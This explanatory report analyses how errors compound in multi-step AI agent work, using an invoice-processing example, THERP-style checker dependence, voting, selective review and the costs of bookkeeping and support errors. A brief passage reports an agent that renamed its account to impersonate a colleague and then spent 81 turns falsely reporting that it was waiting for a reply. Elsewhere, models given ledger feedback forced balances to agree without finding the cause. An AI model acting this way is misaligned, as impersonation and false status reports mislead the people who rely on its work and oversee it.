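For a fair comparison at the invoice company, clerks and the agent would process the same few hundred of the company's invoices under their normal working conditions. An accountant would then mark the results against one set of answers without knowing who had produced which.

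## How errors build up over a task with many steps

An agent that rarely goes wrong at any one step can still get many whole tasks wrong, because each step is another chance to fail. Suppose the agent fails at each step with probability p, the steps are independent, and every one of them has to be right. The chance that it completes a task of n steps is then:

success = (1 − p)^n

THERP uses the same multiplication along the success path of an event tree. The invoice company's agent takes eight steps per invoice. If it gets 0.5% of steps wrong, it completes 0.995⁸, or 96.1%, of invoices correctly and gets about 393 a month wrong. At 0.1% per step, it gets about 80 a month wrong.

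The next table gives the share of tasks with at least one error.

| Error rate per step | 8 steps | 30 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 3.0% | 9.5% |
| 0.5% | 3.9% | 14.0% | 39.4% |
| 1% | 7.7% | 26.0% | 63.4% |

An agent that gets 1% of its steps wrong fails more than half of its tasks once they reach 69 steps.

A company that already has a limit for whole tasks can run the formula backwards. If P is the share of tasks that may fail, the error rate allowed per step is:

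p = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/n)

If the invoice company accepts errors in at most 1% of invoices, each of the eight steps can have an error rate of at most 0.126%, or about one error in 800 steps. For rates this small, dividing the limit by the number of steps gives nearly the same answer (0.125%).

Giving each step an equal share of the allowed errors rarely makes sense, because some steps are much harder than others. The company could allow 0.5% for coding the cost, 0.2% for reading the fields and 0.05% for each of the other six steps, which still comes to just under 1% of invoices. But reading covers ten fields, so 0.2% for the step allows only about 0.02% per field, about a fifteenth of the 0.29% error rate that Garza and colleagues found for one person typing from a form.

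The company also has to count n in the same unit as p. If it measures errors per tool call, n is the number of tool calls, which varies from run to run. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty. Measuring errors per result avoids this problem because every invoice needs eight results.

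### Time horizons and the half-life model

The best-known data on how success falls with task length come from METR, a research nonprofit that gives agents software tasks it has also timed human engineers doing. An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it has a 50% chance of completing. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) warns that this horizon is not how long an agent can work unattended. A ten-hour horizon means an even chance of success on work that takes a skilled person ten hours.

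Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that agents fail at a constant rate for each minute of human work in the task. Statisticians call the chance of failing in the next moment, given success so far, the hazard. If it is constant, success halves with every additional T minutes, where T is the 50% horizon:

success = 0.5^(t/T)

This is the step formula with minutes of human work in place of steps. Doubling the length of the task squares the chance of success. Ord explained this by describing a long task as a series of subtasks, all of which the agent has to complete. The model predicts that an agent's 99% horizon is about a seventieth of its 50% horizon.

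In January 2026 Gus Hamilton refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which has one more parameter, k:

success = 0.5^((t/T)^k)

The hazard is constant if k is 1, falls as the task goes on if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. Hamilton found k below 1 for every model. In February, Ord accepted this result in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* and dropped the assumption of a constant hazard. He put k at about 0.6 for agents and 0.37 for people. On this reading, agents tend to fail early in a task, and people even more so.

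The two models differ greatly at the high success rates that clerical work needs. The table compares them for an agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours.

| | Constant hazard (k = 1) | Falling hazard (k = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Failures on a six-minute task | 0.7% | 4.3% |
| Failures on a one-hour task | 6.7% | 16% |
| Failures on a 40-hour task | 94% | 80% |
| 99% horizon | About nine minutes | About half a minute |

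METR fits a different curve, the log-logistic, which has a similar shape in the middle of the data. Hamilton found that it fitted slightly better than the Weibull, but Ord slightly favours the Weibull as more plausible. According to Ord, the Weibull's 99% horizon is a twentieth of the log-logistic one. If that ratio held for the agent in the table, the log-logistic curve would put its 99% horizon at about ten minutes, compared with half a minute for the Weibull. Both curves fit the data about equally well, so a company that needs 99% success can't tell from the data which jobs are short enough.

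### Easy and hard tasks in one average

Even the hazard's apparent fall may not be real. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same curve. Suppose that an agent never fails on half of its tasks, and that on the other half it has a constant hazard and a 50% horizon of one hour. It completes 75% of one-hour tasks and 62.5% of two-hour tasks. If every task had the same constant hazard, it would complete only 56% (0.75²) of two-hour tasks. The agent therefore seems to become more reliable in the second hour, although its hazard is constant on every task. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to the 2025 paper.

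Zhao used repeated runs of the same task to tell the two explanations apart. If the hazard is constant within each task, an agent is as likely to complete a one-hour task twice as to complete a two-hour task once, however much the tasks differ in difficulty. If the hazard falls during a task, completing the one-hour task twice is as likely as completing a single task longer than two hours. If it rises, the equivalent single task is shorter than two hours.

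In METR's newer data, the median estimate for the strongest models implies an equivalent task of about 1.4 hours, which suggests a rising hazard. None of Zhao's main analyses gave clear evidence of a falling hazard. But the method assumes that the start of a long task is as easy as a short task, and Zhao found that this is not always true.

To test the assumption, Zhao gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, chains of simple calculations in which each step used the previous result. Zhao ran each of the 100 chains eight times at each length. The model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the chain ended there, but in 573 when it continued to 48 steps. On gpt-oss-20b, a second open model, the success rate on the first 48 steps was 31.5 percentage points lower when the chain continued to 96.

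The step formula predicts that a longer task will have more errors in total, but not that the same early steps will have more errors. Most of the effect on the first model came from the longer lists of numbers in its instructions, though they added only 144 tokens (words or parts of words). When Zhao gave the model the second half of the chain as a new problem, starting from the correct value, its failure rate fell back to that of a short task.

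These are small models doing arithmetic without tools, so the effect may be larger or smaller for an invoice agent. The remedy is still worth trying on a long supplier statement. The company could split the statement into sections, check the running total after each one, and start the next section from the checked figure.

Simply trimming what the agent can see may do harm. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, a study of nine models, Mittal (2026) found that success fell faster with the number of steps when agents worked from a shortened history, even though they still had a running record of the state. Zhao's fresh start differed in that someone had supplied the correct value.

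In Mittal's most realistic test, agents followed a chain in which each lookup revealed the next. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded every time with four steps, 87% of the time with eight and 13% with sixteen. Applying the formula to the eight-step result would give 76% (0.87²) at sixteen. The published rates for this test are all multiples of one-fifteenth, which suggests only 15 runs for each. The models are also much weaker than today's. A more serious problem is that Mittal projects 42% success at eight steps from an average success rate of 61% per step, while the formula gives 2%, so the measured results are more useful than the projections.

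### From software to clerical work

METR's tasks are mostly software engineering, with some general reasoning, and their time scale does not transfer well to accounts work. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that the difficulty of METR's tasks for AI hardly changes between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. If a clerk takes four minutes to process an invoice, that time is therefore of little use in predicting how often an agent will get it wrong. METR also had no usable measurements of human time for 29% of its 228 tasks, so it used expert estimates instead.

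The curves become implausible for very short tasks. With k at 0.37, a person with a 50% horizon of ten hours would have a 99% horizon of about 0.4 seconds. Typing a field takes longer than that, yet people get far more than 99% of fields right.

Success may also fall with task length at different rates in different kinds of work. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) notes that agents controlling a body, such as a robot's, may break down after a few actions, while agents using websites can handle the same number.

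Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, tested ten open models on 396 tasks and gave partial credit for the parts each agent completed. The average software score fell from 0.90 on tasks of up to five minutes to 0.44 on tasks of two hours or more. Over the same range, the score for document processing, such as merging customer files with different date formats, fell only from 0.74 to 0.71.

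This is the closest comparison to clerical work, and it suggests that a longer clerical job need not be much harder per step. But agents missed about a quarter of the credit even on the shortest jobs, so it doesn't show that they are reliable at such work. Partial credit also hides some of the decline, because an agent that completes nine parts out of ten earns credit for them but still sends out a wrong document.

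The invoice company needs its own measurements, but it can apply Zhao's point about mixtures. Suppose the agent's average error rate is 0.5% per step, but all the errors fall on 500 awkward invoices, where it gets 10% of steps wrong. It still makes 400 errors a month, but only 57% of the awkward invoices (1 − 0.9⁸) contain one, so about 285 invoices are wrong instead of the 393 that the formula gives. The company would find more of the wrong invoices by checking the awkward ones than by checking all 10,000 lightly.

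### When an early error spoils later steps

If the agent identifies the wrong supplier at step 3, it may carry out the next five steps correctly and still match, code, post, pay and file the invoice under the wrong name. In a similar case from *OfficePrism* (2026), a benchmark of office tasks, an agent had to list the employees in a fraud investigation whose contracts expired before the end of 2025. It treated 29 October 2025 as later than 31 December 2025, so its alert left out one employee. A reader could not have told from the alert's wording that a name was missing.

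This makes p easy to mismeasure, though it does not make the formula wrong. Suppose the agent picks the wrong supplier for 50 invoices a month and makes no other mistakes. An auditor who marks each step's result will find six wrong results on each of those invoices, or 300 of the month's 80,000 steps (0.375%). With p set to that rate, the formula gives 296 wrong invoices instead of 50. To avoid this, the company should count only the first error on each invoice, or test each step separately with correct inputs.

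In Mittal's study, average accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third, and Mittal concludes that agents become more likely to make a new error as a run goes on. But agents rarely recovered from an error, so some of the later mistakes must have been consequences of earlier ones.

Wang and colleagues traced errors through 95 failed runs by teams of agents, mostly on research questions. Half of the errors that led to failure occurred within the first 18% of the run. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, but in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it.

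In another reported case, an agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent its remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply.

Wang and colleagues used a language model, Claude, for the classification, and they have not yet had people check a sample. In runs with human labels, Claude placed the start of the error within one step of the human label 59% of the time. The figures also come only from failed runs, so they can't show how often agents make an early mistake and recover.

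### When the agent repairs its own error

An agent sometimes corrects its own error in time, as with the misread bank account number, and the invoice still comes out right. If the agent repairs a share r of its errors before they do damage, the formula becomes:

success = (1 − p(1 − r))^n

If the error rate is 0.5% per step and half the errors are repaired, the invoice company would have about 198 wrong invoices a month instead of 393. Having a second agent review the work, or several agents vote at each step, can lower the rate in the same way.

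People may be better than agents at correcting their earlier errors. Ord suggested in 2025 that this is why human success falls more slowly than agents' as tasks get longer, though the mixture of stronger and weaker engineers in METR's data could also explain it. In 34 of the failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, agents or their tools responded to a problem, usually by retrying or changing the plan. None of these responses fully removed the mistaken belief or record behind the problem. A new plan typically changed the next action but kept the mistaken belief.

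Agents seem to correct errors more often when something outside the model shows them the discrepancy. *FinBalance* (2026) tests whether models can turn a company's documents into journal entries and a correct balance sheet. The best of six models got 46% of the balance sheets exactly right. When a conventional ledger program applied the model's entries and reported the differences in the balances, the share of balance sheets that were exactly right rose by 30 to 33 percentage points in three model families.

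However, the same feedback made smaller models 13 to 52 points worse at finding inconsistencies in the documents. A model told that the balance is $500 out may make it agree without finding the reason, so a company should check both that the balance agrees and that the model found the cause of the difference.

A repair can also create a new error. Zhang (2026), in *Reliable Agentic Data Systems*, notes that an agent that retries a request may carry it out twice. If the payment system accepts a transfer but times out before confirming it, the invoice agent may schedule the transfer again and pay the supplier twice. Giving every payment a unique reference and having the bank software reject repeats prevents this without relying on the agent to track which payments it has already made.

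### Errors that stay in the records

The formula treats invoices as independent, but they share a ledger and a list of suppliers. An error left in either can affect the agent's work months later.

AccountingBench, a test by the AI company Penrose, had models close the books of a real software business month by month, using a year of its financial data. According to Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won't replace you (yet)* (2025), the strongest models' balances were typically within 1% of a human accountant's after the first month. Later, the overall balances were off by more than 15%, or about half a million dollars. The models sometimes recorded transactions before correctly interpreting the source data, then could not make sense of their own entries and stopped trying to correct them.

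Part of this growth occurs simply because balances carry forward. If each month added a new error of 1%, and nobody corrected the old ones, the books would be about 12% off after a year. The models did somewhat worse than that, which fits the explanation that they became confused, though the comparison is rough. Those models date from 2025. Claude Opus 5 got perfect scores in Mercor's accounting study, but those were for single monthly closes, so they don't show whether newer models have overcome the problem.

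Newer tests suggest that agents still lose track of records. In *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (2026), a model makes a simulated firm's financial decisions month by month. One model used its tools only 11 times in 26 months and never closed the books. In month 27 it decided the firm didn't need to raise money, citing a cash balance of $37.4 million. That was the previous month's figure, and the firm now had $34.4 million.

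The survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026) describes a different pattern in Vending-Bench, in which agents run a simulated vending machine business. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model fell into a loop in some runs and rarely recovered. An average monthly error rate would not accurately describe either kind of run.

Agents that keep their own notes can also introduce errors into them. In *Learning to Remember* (2026), one agent had to add two purchases of 145.50 and 25.99 and saved 166.49 instead of 171.49. It then answered later questions about spending incorrectly, even when it found the right note. Of its 57 wrong answers, 37 came from mistakes in the notes and 20 from mistakes in answering. *Evaluating Memory Structure in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that the most common error among agents keeping accounts in memory was leaving out transactions, but they also duplicated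 some and invented others, including a payment for a sandwich that nobody had mentioned.

When several agents share records, one agent's mistake becomes another's input. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) warn in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* that agents can pass on and reinforce each other's errors this way.

Suppose the agent at the invoice company also updates the list of suppliers, and each month it saves the wrong bank account for a different ten of them. Each supplier sends one invoice a month. In the first month, ten payments go to the wrong account. If nobody corrects the list, 120 do in the twelfth month and 780 over the year, although the agent has made only 120 errors. If the company finds and corrects half of the wrong accounts after each month's payments, the number of misdirected payments settles at about 20 a month. That number depends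 as much on how quickly the company corrects the list as on the agent's error rate.

Zhang recommends checking at "commit points", where an agent makes a claim that others will rely on, takes an action that it can't undo, or saves something for later use. For the invoice agent, those are posting an entry, releasing a payment and changing a supplier's details. The company should count errors in supplier details separately and set a stricter limit for them than for errors that affect only one invoice.

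## How checking lowers the error rate, and where it fails

Checking lowers the error rate only by the share of errors that it catches. If a clerk reviews every invoice, the rate that remains is:

residual error rate = error rate × chance that the reviewer misses an error

The invoice company's agent gets 0.5% of steps wrong, which makes 393 wrong invoices a month. A reviewer who misses 10% of them leaves about 39.

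This assumes that the reviewer repairs every error found and never spoils a correct invoice. Suppose the reviewer also queries 2% of the 9,607 correct invoices and changes a quarter of those to something wrong. That adds 48 errors, so 87 wrong invoices remain instead of 39. Dastidar (2026), in *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?*, gives a formula that allows for both problems:

success after checking = p(1 − fb) + (1 − p)cr

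Here p is the agent's success rate, c is the share of errors that the check catches, and r is the share of caught errors that it repairs. Similarly, f is the share of correct results that the check wrongly flags, and b is the share of those flagged results that it then spoils. Checking helps only if (1 − p)cr is larger than pfb, and this condition gets harder to meet as the agent improves. If a better agent got only 50 invoices wrong, the same reviewer would repair 45 and spoil about 50, and the company would be slightly better off without the review.

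### What THERP assumes about a checker

THERP treats checking as a task that can itself fail. For a routine check with written materials, such as comparing an entry with a document, the handbook gives a probability of 0.1 that the checker misses an error. The probability is 0.2 without written materials, and 0.01 if the checker takes an active part, for example by making a separate measurement. A clerk who retypes the total from the invoice and lets the software compare the two figures is probably closer to the active checker than one who glances down a list.

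These estimates have an error factor of 5, so the 0.1 could be anything from 0.02 to 0.5. For the invoice company, that means between 8 and 197 wrong invoices a month.

Analysts using THERP estimate errors before they account for any checks. In a worked example from an NRC guide to the method, three licensed operators are in the control room, but the first analysis considers the actions of only one. The invoice company should likewise measure its agent's errors with the checks switched off, so that it doesn't count the same caught errors twice.

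### When the checker repeats the mistake

The 0.1 applies when the checker's mistakes are independent of the worker's, and often they aren't. *Solutions for Enhanced Legacy Probabilistic Risk Assessment Tools and Methodologies* (Ulrich, Boring and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways tasks can depend on each other. One task may lead directly to the next, as when the agent writes "matches the purchase order" beside an entry and the clerk accepts the note without opening the order. Or the same conditions may affect both tasks, as when the agent and the clerk read the same blurred scan. Dependence can also help, since someone who has just noticed a mistake may take more care with the next task.

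THERP has five levels of dependence, each with its own formula, in which N is the chance that an independent checker would miss the error. The last two columns show the results for the 393 wrong invoices when N is 0.1.

| Dependence | Chance of a miss | With N = 0.1 | Wrong invoices left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 10% | 39 |
| Low | (1 + 19N) / 20 | 14.5% | 57 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N) / 7 | 22.9% | 90 |
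| High | (1 + N) / 2 | 55% | 216 |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 393 |

Under high dependence, even a checker who would catch every error when working independently (N = 0) misses half of them. Training the checker to be twice as careful would lower the 216 only to about 206, whereas reducing the dependence from high to low would lower it to 57.

The NRC's SPAR-H worksheet sets the level of dependence between two tasks according to whether the same crew does both, whether they are close together in time, whether they happen in the same place, and whether the second comes with new information. If the same crew acts again soon afterwards in the same place, dependence is complete, even with new information. Dependence is moderate if a different crew acts soon afterwards and low if a different crew acts later. By analogy, an agent that rereads its own entry in the same session should get no credit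 for lowering the error rate, and a clerk who reviews the entry straight away should get only moderate credit. The worksheet's categories describe control rooms, so this is a starting assumption for the company to test.

Adding reviewers also helps less than multiplying their miss rates would suggest. The worksheet sets dependence to at least moderate for the third failure in a series and at least high for the fourth. Under those rules, if the first reviewer is independent and leaves 39 wrong invoices, a second leaves about 9 and a third about 5. Three independent reviewers would leave fewer than one. According to Ulrich and colleagues, the US standard for these risk assessments also calls for a floor on the joint probability, so that a long chain of people cannot produce an implausibly small estimate.

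Data entry may be a real example of strong dependence. In the studies that Garza and colleagues pooled, double entry only halved the error rate, as THERP's formula for high dependence predicts. If two typists' errors were independent, the typists would rarely make the same error in the same field, and comparing their versions would expose almost all the errors. The match with THERP could be a coincidence, because the single-entry and double-entry rates come from different sets of studies and the person who settles differences between the versions also makes mistakes.

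### How often people catch an agent's mistakes

People reviewing a computer's suggestion can do much worse than THERP's 10%. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience rated about 20% of the mammograms incorrectly. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% incorrectly and very experienced ones about 54%.

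Rating a mammogram requires judgement, and no document contains the answer. It is more like reviewing how the invoice company's agent coded a cost than comparing a total with the invoice, so a clerk should do better on totals.

The radiologists also often saw wrong suggestions, in 12 of the last 40 mammograms. An agent's mistakes are usually rarer, and people are worse at finding rare things. In an experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (*Rare items often missed in visual searches*, 2005), volunteers missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. If the agent sends ten payments a month to the wrong account, a reviewer has to find one wrong payment in a thousand.

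People may also have a sensible reason to check less. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who hands tasks to an AI system and chooses how much effort to spend checking the results. More effort catches more errors, but with diminishing returns, so the worker weighs the benefit of a correct result against the effort.

With the paper's example values, if the AI gets 35% of tasks wrong, the best choice for a worker who is a good checker with average efficiency is to check hard enough to catch about 58% of the errors. At an error rate of 10%, the worker's best choice catches about 21%, and below about 6% it is not to check at all. The company usually loses more from an error than the worker does, so the worker's best choice can be too little checking for the company.

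These figures come from a theoretical model with invented values, so only their direction is informative. That direction agrees with the experiments Huang and colleagues summarise. People tend to rely more on AI advice when tasks are harder and less predictable, even if the AI is less accurate there, and they check less carefully under time pressure or a heavy mental load, as in an accounts department at the end of the month.

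Fluent text probably also makes errors harder to notice. A clerk who is unsure may leave a question mark or an empty box, whereas an agent's wrong entry can look as tidy as its correct ones. In *When Errors Become Narratives*, people caught about 70% of the silent failures. At that rate, the company's reviewers would miss about 118 of the 393 wrong invoices.

The invoice company can measure its reviewers' catch rate by planting errors. It could mix 100 invoices with known mistakes into the normal queue over a few months, with a block that stops the software from paying them. If the reviewers find 70, their estimated catch rate is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 60% to 79%. The planted errors should resemble the agent's real ones, because a reviewer who spots a missing digit may still overlook a plausible but wrong account. Planting errors also makes errors more common, which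 may keep reviewers more alert.

### Sending only the doubtful cases to a person

In selective review, a person sees only the cases that some signal marks as doubtful, which saves reviewing time. The success rate of the whole arrangement is:

success = s × a + (1 − s) × h

Here s is the share of cases that go through without review, a is the agent's success rate on those cases, and h is the success rate on the cases that people review.

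*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applied this to 16 AI agents and 750 questions about patients' medical records, such as whether someone in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. Each agent gave a verdict and a percentage confidence. The researchers chose a confidence cut-off for each agent, below which its answers would go to a clinician, and tested it on separate cases.

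Two of the agents, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, were almost equally accurate, at 72.8% and 72.5%. But to reach a target of 76% accuracy for agent and reviewers combined, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 only 29.6%.

The difference came from how well the agents' confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. Given one right and one wrong answer picked at random, Sonnet 5 had higher confidence in the right one about 68% of the time and GPT-5.4 about 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. The formula implies that about 84% of Sonnet 5's unreviewed answers were right, and about 78% of GPT-5.4's. Across the 16 agents, accuracy was almost unrelated to how informative their confidence was, so a company cannot infer one from the other.

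Some agents' confidence ratings were too coarse to be useful. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five different confidence values in 750 cases, and the only cut-off that met the researchers' requirements sent every case to a person.

Chatrath and colleagues assumed, but did not measure, that people would be right on 90% of the cases they reviewed. That is optimistic if the signal works, because the doubtful cases are then the hard ones. In their sensitivity analysis, Sonnet 5's arrangement would still qualify if reviewers were right only 68% of the time, while GPT-5.4's would need 81%. The 90% assumption also means that no cut-off can raise success above 90%. Even with a target of 85%, every agent needed people to review more than 90% of its cases.

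Few accounts departments would accept 76%, but the same reasoning applies at lower error rates. Suppose the company uses the signal to choose 20% of its invoices for review, this group includes 60% of the 393 wrong invoices, and the reviewer misses 10% of the errors in it. That leaves 181 errors, of which 157 were outside the group and 24 were missed by the reviewer. Reviewing a random 20% would leave 322.

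The company could review every invoice with a new bank account, an unfamiliar supplier or an amount above the purchase order, rather than choosing invoices by the agent's confidence. These rules don't depend on the agent noticing its own mistake, and they direct reviewers to the errors that would cost most, which a confidence score does not. The company still needs its random sample to learn what the rules miss.

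### Checks by ordinary software

Ordinary software applies the same test to the ten-thousandth invoice as to the first. It can check that the net amount and tax add up to the total, and that the company has not already paid an invoice with the same number from the same supplier. International bank account numbers (IBANs) include two check digits that let software detect any single wrong digit. In a three-way match, software compares the invoice with the purchase order and the record of goods received, so it can stop an invoice for twelve desks when only ten arrived.

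Whether such a check is independent depends on where its data comes from. If the software takes the goods record from the warehouse system, the agent's misreading cannot affect that record. But if the agent also created the goods record from the supplier's invoice, the match compares the agent's reading with itself and will pass. The arithmetic check has a similar weakness, because an agent that misreads the total may adjust the tax to make the figures add up.

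Software can only test what someone has written a rule for. The rules program in the Brazilian tax test, for example, missed every defect that required judgement. An arithmetic check will not show that the agent filed a standing desk under the wrong account.

Recalculation is a slightly more flexible check. Dastidar tested it on 400 spreadsheet tasks with Leni, a business analysis agent made by Dastidar's own company. After Leni saved a workbook, ordinary spreadsheet software recalculated every formula, and a small language model compared the new values with the request. The check flagged 8 of the 40 wrong workbooks and none of the 357 correct ones, and Leni then repaired 6 of the 8.

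The check had no false alarms, but it left 34 of the 40 errors in place. Recalculating can reveal that a formula's value differs from what the agent expected, but it can't show that the agent chose the wrong formula. It would also miss many of the logic errors that Panko describes in people's spreadsheets.

### One model checking another

A language model can check things nobody has written a rule for, such as whether a memo line fits the account. But it may make the same mistakes as the model that did the work.

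In Dastidar's test, the checker was normally a model of about four billion parameters that the company had trained to compare spreadsheet values. In a small experiment, the much larger model that had produced the workbook did the comparison instead, and the number of repaired workbooks fell from six to two. This fits the idea that a model tends to accept its own work, but each figure comes from a single run, and a difference of four workbooks could easily be chance. The experiment also did not include a large model from another company as the checker, so it cannot separate the effect of the checker's independence from that of its special training.

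*Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (Cho and Sun, 2026) studied AI checking on a larger scale, with 8,495 questions about companies' financial reports. GPT-5.4 mini answered each question. A stronger model, GPT-6 Luna, scored the answer from 0 to 1 and explained what was wrong, and GPT-5.4 mini then revised it. The scoring and revision went on for ten rounds.

In the main group of 7,495 questions, feedback raised the share of correct answers from 53.6% in the first round to 78.3% in the second and 88.7% in the tenth, which removed about three-quarters of the errors. The remaining errors were harder to identify. If the workflow released an answer after three scores in a row of at least 0.90, 8.2% of the released answers were wrong, and requiring five such scores lowered this only to 6.7%. If each score were an independent check, two more should have removed far more of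 the errors.

A second attempt can also increase the number of errors that get through. On 1,476 particularly hard questions, the workflow released 31.71% of answers if it stopped after the first round with a cut-off of 0.90, and 13.46% of those were wrong. Allowing one revision raised the share released to 62.87% and the error rate only slightly, to 14.44%. But the number of wrong answers released more than doubled, from about 63 to 134, because the workflow answered about twice as many questions.

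Only a perfect score of 1 was a reliable signal. On the hard questions, requiring that score released 18.29% of answers within ten rounds, with 1.48% wrong. A company could not have learned from the scores alone that 0.95 was too low and 1 was enough. Cho and Sun could tell because their questions came from a benchmark with known answers, so software did most of the marking. A company using their method on its own work would need experts to mark possibly thousands of answers.

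Some precautions make an AI checker more independent. It can be a different model, preferably from a different developer, although models trained on much the same text may still share mistakes. It should read the original invoice without first seeing the agent's answer or reasoning. It can also redo the task and compare results, which makes a plausible explanation less likely to mislead it. None of this guarantees independence, so the company should also test the AI checker on the planted errors.

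### Several attempts and a vote

The agent can also do a step several times and take the most common answer. Suppose it miscodes 4% of invoices, or 400 a month, and each attempt is independent. At least two of three attempts would be wrong on about 0.47% of invoices, so a majority vote would leave at most about 47 errors a month.

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), Elliot Meyerson and colleagues used voting among AI agents to solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between pegs. Their version had 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, and a single wrong move spoils the solution. Each agent chose only one move, based on the current position, and the system collected votes until one move was three votes ahead of the others.

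If each vote is right with probability p, the votes are independent and there are only two candidate answers, the chance that the right one wins by a lead of k votes is:

p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

If each vote is 99% accurate and a move needs a three-vote lead to win, the wrong move wins about once in 970,000 steps. Without voting, an agent with that accuracy would almost certainly fail within the first thousand steps.

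The puzzle is unusually well suited to voting because every move has one correct answer and the researchers gave the agents a rule for finding it, so most mistakes were presumably random slips. Invoice errors can come from misunderstanding a rule, and voting can make those errors more likely. If the agent misunderstands the coding rule for standing desks and picks the wrong account nine times in ten, the formula gives the correct account about one chance in 730 of winning the vote.

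In practice, some of an agent's errors are consistent and others are random. Suppose half of the 400 coding errors fall on invoices that the agent always gets wrong, and the other half are random. A majority vote over three runs would leave all 200 consistent errors and about 12 random ones. The company already needs to run the test invoices several times to measure consistency, and those runs show in advance how much voting would help. The company should take the vote before the agent acts, because running a payment step three times would pay the supplier three times.

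### Combining checks

Checks that share no data or staff can still miss the same errors, because some errors are harder to find than others. Suppose two checks each catch 60% of the 393 wrong invoices. If they miss errors independently, multiplying their chances of a miss leaves about 63 errors. But if 60% of the errors are obvious and the rest are subtle, both checks may catch the same obvious ones, leaving about 157.

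The company therefore gains most from a second check that looks for different errors from the first. Software can test totals, duplicates and bank details, which leaves clerks more time for the coding and matching decisions that software cannot judge. The clerks' catch rate may then fall, because the software has already removed the easiest errors to see. To find out how many errors get through all the checks, the company has to plant known errors before the first check and count how many are left after the last.

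## What errors cost in bookkeeping, support and analysis

Errors that get past every check cost far more in some kinds of work than in others. A single error limit for a company's ledger, customer service and reports will probably be too strict for some of this work and too lax for the rest. The table compares the three kinds of work on four questions.

| | Bookkeeping | Customer support | Analysis |
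|---|---|---|---|
| How soon does an error show? | Often within a month, when someone reconciles the accounts | When the customer acts on the answer, or never if the customer doesn't complain | When a reader checks the sources, which may never happen |
| Can anyone undo it? | Usually, until a payment leaves, the company files a tax return or it publishes its accounts | The company can correct the answer, but the customer may already have spent money | The author can reissue the document, but not always reverse a decision based on it |
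| Who bears the loss? | Mostly the company, sometimes a supplier | The customer, unless the company pays compensation | The client, and anyone affected by the client's decision |
| How far does it spread? | One entry, or every later entry that uses the same record | Everyone who asks the same question | Every reader, and every document that repeats the finding |

### Bookkeeping

Most bookkeeping errors are cheap to fix because they stay inside the company for a while. If the invoice company's agent codes 50 furniture purchases as repairs and a clerk notices before the year ends, correcting each entry takes about ten minutes. At $30 an hour, that is $5 per entry, or $250 for all 50.

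The cost rises once the company has filed its tax return. Repairs usually reduce taxable profit at once, while furniture often does so over several years, so a return that counts furniture as repairs may understate the tax. The company then needs an accountant to amend the return (perhaps $400 for four hours' work) and may owe interest or a penalty. If the company has also published its accounts and the error is material, meaning large enough to affect readers' decisions, it may have to issue corrected accounts.

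A wrong payment is harder to undo, because someone else now has the money. In August 2020 Citibank, which handled loan payments for the cosmetics company Revlon, meant to send Revlon's lenders about $7.8 million in interest. Its staff misunderstood the settings in the payment software, three people approved the transfer, and the bank sent nearly $900 million of its own money. Citibank noticed the next day, but some lenders refused to return about $500 million. A judge ruled in 2021 that they could keep it, and an appeals court overturned that ruling in September 2022.

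People made this mistake, not AI, and few companies handle payments of that size. But the invoice company could lose money the same way on a smaller scale. Even if a clerk spots a mistaken $5,000 payment the next morning, the company may not get the money back.

Good figures on the average cost of bookkeeping errors are hard to find. Accounting Today's *84% of execs trust AI is accurate* cites a survey by OneStream, a finance software company, where 72% of respondents said bad data had cost their organisation $500,000 or more. Those losses are respondents' estimates and cover bad data of every kind, so a company can't use them to estimate the cost of a single wrong entry.

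### Customer support

A support agent's mistake reaches the customer as soon as the agent sends its answer. The customer usually can't tell that the answer is wrong, because they asked about something they didn't know.

The best-known case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), decided by the Civil Resolution Tribunal, a small-claims body in British Columbia. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot replied that people who had already travelled could apply for the discount within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought two tickets at full price and applied in time. The airline refused because its policy, which was on a web page the chatbot had linked to, ruled out applications after travel.

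Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot had told Moffatt. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website. It saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another. Air Canada had to pay C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

The sum is trivial for an airline, but Moffatt needed 15 months to get it. Air Canada admitted in February 2023 that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but still did not pay the refund. Many customers would have given up and borne the loss, so complaints are a poor measure of a support agent's error rate. If an agent misinforms 50 customers a month and one in ten complains, the company receives five complaints.

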